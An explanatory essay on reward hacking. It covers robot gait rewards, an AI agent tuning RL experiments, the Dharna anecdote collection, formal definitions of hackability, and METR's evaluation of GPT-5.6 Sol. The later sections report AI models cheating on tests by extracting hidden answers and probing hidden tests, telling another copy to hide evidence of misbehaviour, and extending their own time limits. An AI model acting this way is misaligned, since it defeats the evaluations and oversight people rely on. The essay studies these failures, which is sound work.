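A movement scores 1 point if the discriminator classifies it as a recording, 0.75 if the discriminator is uncertain ($D = 0$), and 0 if the movement is clearly the robot's own. Training adds this score to the task reward. A robot sliding towards its goal on its hips would still get the task reward but hardly any points for style.

With the resulting policies, a physical four-legged robot moved efficiently and changed gait naturally. The examples replaced the long lists of penalties that engineers often write to stop unnatural movement. Such lists can backfire. *PALo* (2025) warns that policies may exploit loopholes in overly complex rewards and move unnaturally or unstably.

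Imitating examples can limit a robot when the task needs different movements. Kang and colleagues tested this in simulation with KAIST HOUND, using examples of movement on flat ground. Policies that learned through a discriminator succeeded about as often on flat ground as the team's own method, but they used more energy on flat ground, hurdles and stepping stones. The team suspects that imitating the examples made the policies less flexible.

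Their own method uses examples as a starting point that the policy can depart from. The optimisation program took eight minutes to produce 15.5 hours of trotting and bounding, all on flat ground and without any sideways movement. A neural network learned to turn a code of 16 numbers into the motor torques for one of these gaits, and the team then froze it. During reinforcement learning, the policy picks the code and can switch gait twice a second. It also adds a correction $a$ to each joint:

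$$\tau = \tau_{\text{gait}} + k_p\,(q_{\text{default}} + 0.2\,a - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{gait}}$ is the torque from the frozen network. The other terms act like a spring and a damper, with strengths $k_p$ and $k_d$, and pull the joint angle $q$ towards a target. The correction can shift this target away from the default angle.

On flat ground, the frozen network supplied most of the torque in the physical robot's rear leg. The corrections mattered more when the robot jumped over a log, which the examples did not cover. They also supplied the sideways hip movements the robot needed to turn on the spot. When one of its legs broke during a walk, larger corrections helped it keep its balance.

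The choice of examples still restricts the robot. Kang and colleagues compared five gaits in simulation and kept only the trot and the bound, which were the most reliable. Galloping and pronking occasionally used less energy than bounding but failed more often. Shafiee's robot crossed its gaps by pronking, but HOUND cannot select that gait.

The team also measured what a robot loses when it has only one gait. They tested three policies across many terrains and speeds and compared each one with the best of the three in each case. The average shortfall was 5 per cent for the policy that could choose between the two gaits, 13 per cent for the one that could only bound, and 25 per cent for the one that could only trot.

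Kang and colleagues still needed penalties even though their robot learned from good examples. A simple reward was enough in simulation, but they added terms for style so that the physical robot would cross obstacles more cautiously. The robot moves mainly forwards and backwards. At commanded speeds above 2 metres per second, its training included no sideways movement and almost no turning.

It can also be hard to find an example of every movement the robot needs. Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, taught a physical robot with wheels on its four legs to stand up, drive on two wheels and sit down again. As the example for sitting down, they used the standing-up movement played backwards, which was enough to help the robot find a workable way to sit.

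### An AI agent that revised the rewards

Engineers can spend weeks adjusting rewards and rerunning the training. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, handed most of this work to an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude running in a coding tool. A person set broad goals, such as tuning two learning methods. The agent edited the rewards and the terrain, started training runs, stopped those that hung or went badly, and chose what to try next. It ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, the DHAV1, which had to follow speed commands on rough ground.

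Early runs earned an average reward of 7 to 10, and the best policy earned 153.4. That does not mean it walked fifteen times better, because the agent had changed the formula in between. The total reward is a weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

so doubling every weight $w_i$ doubles the total even if the robot moves in exactly the same way.

In one of the later runs, for example, the agent raised the two weights for following commands from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4. The reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the error in the robot's speed also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282. Since these two terms made up most of the reward, multiplying the old total by 8/7 gives a fair estimate of the effect of the new weights alone. The result is about 175, so the entire gain came from the change of scale.

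The agent and the researchers therefore compared runs by speed error, which does not depend on the weights. Dividing each reward term by its weight also works. By that measure, two sets of runs with total rewards of about 116 and 155 followed commands almost equally well.

The effect of a penalty's weight also depends on the other rewards and penalties. In an early run, the agent set the penalties for body height and tilt to 10 each and penalised contact forces heavily. Every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground. The best policy came from a later run with the same two penalties of 10, but with stronger rewards for following commands and a much smaller penalty for contact forces.

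Survival rates were also unreliable. One of the two learning methods produced policies that survived most episodes by standing still. The agent could tell from their large speed errors and their lack of progress to harder terrain, and it concentrated on the other method.

The simulator kept freezing on terrain with boxes and stair-like steps, so the agent also removed that part of the task and used slopes and random bumps instead. This allowed training to finish, but the best policy was never trained on steps. Khandelwal and Gupta also report that reruns reproduced the best result five times. The reported figures are identical to the original's, which suggests that the runs used the same random numbers. If so, the reruns provide little evidence of how well the same settings would work with different random numbers.

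The agent judged the policies from logs and measurements. Khandelwal and Gupta do not describe anyone watching the robot walk or testing the policies on a physical robot. The penalties for height and tilt had fallen almost to zero by the end of the best run, so the robot was probably upright and not sliding on its hips, but it could have been dragging a foot without the agent noticing.

### Watching the robot as well as the score

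Engineers can catch many unexpected movements by playing back some of the attempts, including the ones with the highest scores. Sripada and Warrier could not have learned from a reward curve that their robot was hopping like a frog, and Krcah did not know that his record-breaking jumpers were falling over until he watched them. Engineers should also use more than one viewpoint, as the example of the hand in front of the camera shows.

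Measuring things that the reward leaves out also helps. Ishihara and colleagues could see from the leg speeds that forbidding floor contact had made the legs swing faster. In Yang's balancing task, the reward rose during training, but only the record of which controller was active shows that the recovery controller was still active most of the time.

Playing back a few attempts mostly reveals common behaviours. If a robot does something dangerous in one attempt out of a hundred, someone who watches 20 attempts has about an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Watching 300 would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent, but at 20 seconds each it would take an hour and forty minutes, five times as long as the 2021 ANYmal policy took to train.

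## What can be inferred about learned systems in general

Watching recordings tells an engineer about one robot. People who retell cases like these often draw a wider lesson from them, about learned systems that nobody has watched closely. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A reward fixes what counts as success and leaves the means open.
2. Training searches through more means than any designer could list.
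3. A trained system may therefore have abilities that nobody specified or tested for.

The first step is truer of some rewards than of others. The arm that pushed the can was rewarded only for where the can ended up, whereas a reward for moving like a German Shepherd depends on the movement itself. Most of the robots fall in between. ANYmal's reward did not specify a trot, for example, but tight joint limits on the robot that learned to walk, trot and bounce ruled out most other movements before training began.

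The second step is literally true, since the search that produced the six-legged robot's elbow walk tried 40 million controllers, more than anyone could list. But the search tried less than one in $10^{39}$ of the possible settings, and training often misses methods that people find obvious, such as sliding a flat object to the edge of a table to pick it up. Designers also don't need a list, because a single height limit excludes every gait that involves lying down.

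The trouble comes from rules that seem too obvious to write down. Dharna and colleagues give an example from a physical fusion reactor, which holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable, but partly by using coils installed for another purpose. The reactor's physicists knew this strained the machine and asked the network's developers not to do it again. The developers removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it.

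The third step needs more care, because "tested" can mean either scored during training or observed by a person. The humanoid's hip gait had already been scored and kept in the collection before anyone saw it, so it was untested only in the second sense. An ability that training never exercised would be a stronger finding, but the robots offer only mild examples. ANYmal, for instance, kept walking when its team froze the clock reading it received, which had always counted down during training.

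### Twenty-six anecdotes and two claims

Dharna and colleagues published their collection in August 2026. Its 26 anecdotes draw on the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved. The other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts, in some cases with details added by the people involved. Only three of the 26 are about robots. The rest cover subjects such as board games, chatbots, mathematics and quantum optics.

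The collection concentrates on surprises that turned up during other work. It mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers design a situation to see whether a model will, say, blackmail someone. This protects the collection from the complaint that the researchers provoked the behaviour they reported.

One of its main claims is that very different algorithms find similar exploits. Sims's towers and Ha's tall walker both fell towards their goal, and two other simulated robots learned to move with their feet off the ground. An example from outside robotics is CycleGAN, a network that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. It scored well if the restored photograph matched the original. A map holds too little detail for that, so the network stored the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. One roof looked plain grey on the map, but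 its black dots reappeared in the restored photograph.

When different algorithms find the same exploit, the likely cause is something their setups share. Sims and Ha both scored forward progress and let the search lengthen the body, so switching algorithms would probably not have prevented the exploit in either case.

The other main claim, made by Dharna and colleagues, is that *foundation models* have not removed the problem and can "supercharge" it. These are large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or video and then adapted to particular tasks. In one of their cases, a program had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. Klissarov's team based part of the program's reward on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The program succeeded in an unprecedented 40 per cent of attempts.

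The program was scored on finding the Oracle, a character in the game, but it had never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations in the game and makes every monster keep changing its appearance. Often a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted that as finding it. Earlier algorithms had not discovered this trick. The team suspects that guidance from a language model led the program to explore more of the game.

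Prior knowledge protected against an exploit in another case. OpenAI trained a Minecraft player to imitate videos of people, then trained it further with rewards for making tools. It learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which earned the reward but gave it no usable item. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games did not learn to do this, perhaps because it had a stronger tendency to craft items properly. The anecdotes therefore support the claim that foundation models do not solve the problem. They give much weaker support to the claim that such models make it worse, which would require comparing how often the exploits occur with and without them.

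### The missing denominator

Researchers tell these stories because the results surprised them, and few people write up a robot that walked as expected, so we can't infer from the number of stories how often learned systems behave surprisingly. Suppose researchers train 10,000 policies. If 1 per cent behave surprisingly and researchers write up a quarter of those cases, there will be 25 anecdotes. There will also be 25 if half behave surprisingly and researchers write up only one case in 200.

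The anecdotes therefore cannot establish the claim by Dharna and colleagues that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception". Teams often fix an odd result and move on without reporting it, so the true rate may be higher than it looks, but nobody can tell from the anecdotes alone.

A single case is enough, however, to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Two teams believed that a robot could not walk with its feet off the ground, and both were wrong. Some of the robot studies also show how often a behaviour appeared. For example, all ten training runs on flat ground gave Fu's robot a tilted gait, although that rate applies to one robot and one reward.

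Surprise also depends on what the observer already knows. Dharna and colleagues describe how the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled particles of light. He was sure that his equipment could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a way to produce ten. After days of discussion, he realised that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s he had not known about. A specialist in that technique might have been less surprised.

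One can reply that the designers' surprise is what matters in practice, because they write the penalties and checks. If they leave out a danger, it is still a danger even if another expert could have predicted it. The fusion physicists knew about the strain on their machine, but the network's training did not account for it.

Another objection is that a gait policy only produces motor commands and has no general aims. A humanoid that glides on its hips has not decided to evade a rule, and it would not look for loopholes if someone gave it another task. Words such as "mischief" suggest a character that persists across tasks, and the robot cases provide no evidence of one.

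The three-step argument does not need such a character, though. A policy can damage a machine without aiming to, and it can even behave differently under test without knowing what a test is. In 2001, Wilke's team wanted to keep mutations from speeding up the simple self-copying programs it was studying, so it tested every mutant separately and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's particular inputs and to copy quickly again afterwards.

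### Three meanings of "emergent"

People often call unanticipated behaviour "emergent", but they mean different things by it. In the robot papers it usually means that no term in the reward specified the behaviour, as with the three gaits of Fu's robot. Dharna and colleagues, writing about language models, use the word for abilities that nobody explicitly trained and that smaller models lack. Other writers mean that a system goes suddenly from incompetent to competent.

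A behaviour can fit one meaning without fitting the others. The football robot's spin was not in the reward, but nobody showed that learning it required a larger network. The robot's joints could always make that movement, and a skilled engineer might have programmed it by hand, given enough time. The spin was unforeseen but hardly a new kind of ability, and the same is true of most movements that robots have learned.

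Suddenness is harder to establish than it looks, because it can depend on the measure. Suppose that a robot has to clear ten hurdles in a row, and that its chance of clearing each one rises steadily during training:

| Chance of clearing one hurdle | Chance of clearing all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone who records only completed courses sees almost nothing for a long time and then a leap. Someone who counts hurdles sees steady progress.

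An old ability used in an unforeseen way may matter as much to an engineer as a new one. Leaping off tall boxes was hardly a new ability for ANYmal, but its team still had to prevent it.

### A definition of reward hacking without surprise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the observer's surprise with a comparison between two reward functions. One is the true reward, which captures what people want. The other is the *proxy*, the formula that training uses. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for a policy's overall score under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its score under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

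$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the proxy ranks some policy above another that is truly better.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom cannot reverse the owner's preference, because the one room it leaves out is never worth more than a room it counts.

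This safety is fragile, since it assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Allowing a policy to act at random brings hackability back, as an invented example with a walking robot shows:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Slide on one hip | 3 | 6 |
| Walk | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin, then walk or stand still | 5 | 5 |

The two rewards rank the first three policies the same way. But sliding scores higher than the coin toss under the proxy (6 to 5) and lower under the true reward (3 to 5).

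Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This remains true if only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are allowed. But if the set of policies is finite, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

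The theorem is about what could happen, so it does not settle the matter against reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked. The definition counts even pairs of policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue a solution to climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes will not find one. The proofs also assume finite numbers of situations and actions, whereas a real joint can take any angle in its range.

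A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), sets a more practical threshold by comparing the result with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of the two definitions. By this standard, circling in a lagoon is reward hacking if the true aim is to finish the race, because an ordinary human player does better. Pushing a can to the pot is not reward hacking if only the can's final position matters.

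### Do stronger learners exploit flaws more?

A flaw can be harmless for years because no algorithm is good enough to exploit it. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated half-cheetah that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically tested whether more capable learners do worse under flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable weights as the smallest, and measured both the true and the flawed reward.

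| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health counted too little | No | No |
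| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counted too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk used in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, cars had to join a motorway from a slip road. Small networks let their cars merge, while larger ones stopped theirs on the slip road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down.

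An example with invented numbers shows why this scored well. If one car merges and all 21 cars slow to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25, and every driver takes 120 seconds to cover 3 kilometres. If the car stops and the other 20 travel at 30, the average speed rises to 28.6, and those 20 drivers take 100 seconds. But the stopped driver is stuck, and if the simulation counts that journey as 1,000 seconds, the average journey time is about 143 seconds.

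Training time and fineness of control mattered as well as size. In Riverraid, longer training under a reward that gave smooth movement too little weight first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and reduced the true one. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated even where hacking occurred. A proxy that tracks the real goal early in training can therefore fail later.

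More capable learners sometimes did better. When the Riverraid reward favoured surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points in the real game. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe.

The five-out-of-nine figure does not apply to rewards in general, because the team wrote the flaws on purpose. The insulin result also depends on whose goal counts as the true one. The larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but spent more on insulin, which is a failure only for someone who puts cost first. The sudden changes may be less abrupt than they seem, because a steep but continuous decline can look like a jump when a study samples only a few network sizes. The traffic case is more convincing because the behaviour itself changed, from merging to stopping.

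The same study tested ways to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, smaller network. Each method did little better than guessing on at least one task.

### A language model with three scores

These networks were small, and each learned one task. For a large language model, the best recent measurement in this area comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In June 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

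METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

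| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measure of what the model can do. The test itself causes some of the instability, because only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

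METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up, but it did not publish the percentage. This is still better evidence than an anecdote, because METR ran a fixed set of tasks and applied one definition of cheating. The count includes only detected cheating, and METR believes that the prompts and task wording can affect it. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

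### What carries over from robots

The basic mechanism applies well to other learned systems. A hidden test suite is meant to measure whether a program works, much as a camera picture was meant to show whether a robot hand had grasped an object, but in both cases something else could produce the same result. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the same pattern in language models trained on human preferences, which often wrote text that scored very highly under the learned reward but badly with human raters. The main remedy, checking something that the score leaves out, also applies.

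A robot's motors and joints restrict what it can do, and testing it on hardware exposes many simulator exploits. These physical limits do not apply to learned systems that are only software, and a program that writes programs can interfere with its own test. Dharna and colleagues describe an automated research system called The AI Scientist, whose experiments had a two-hour limit. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited its code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

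Language models also differ from gait policies in that they receive their tasks in words. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task rules out, and a model that breaks a rule it was given in words provides evidence about how well it follows instructions. A robot sliding on its hips provides no such evidence, because a gait policy can be told to keep its feet on the ground only through the reward, the body or the rules of the simulation.

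The robot cases, even the hand in front of the camera, also give no reason to expect deliberate concealment. But OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reason about how it was being evaluated. Evidence about such behaviour has to come from language models.

The harm done so far is also a poor guide to the harm learned systems could do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that known exploits of flawed rewards have typically led to unintended but benign behaviour. Most of the robots were simulated, which is part of the reason their behaviour was benign.

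The cheating METR found was easy to see, and OpenAI detected and reported it, so METR thinks worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. By contrast, an engineer who sees fewer odd gaits in a walking robot can usually trust that its gait has improved, as long as the camera shows the whole robot.
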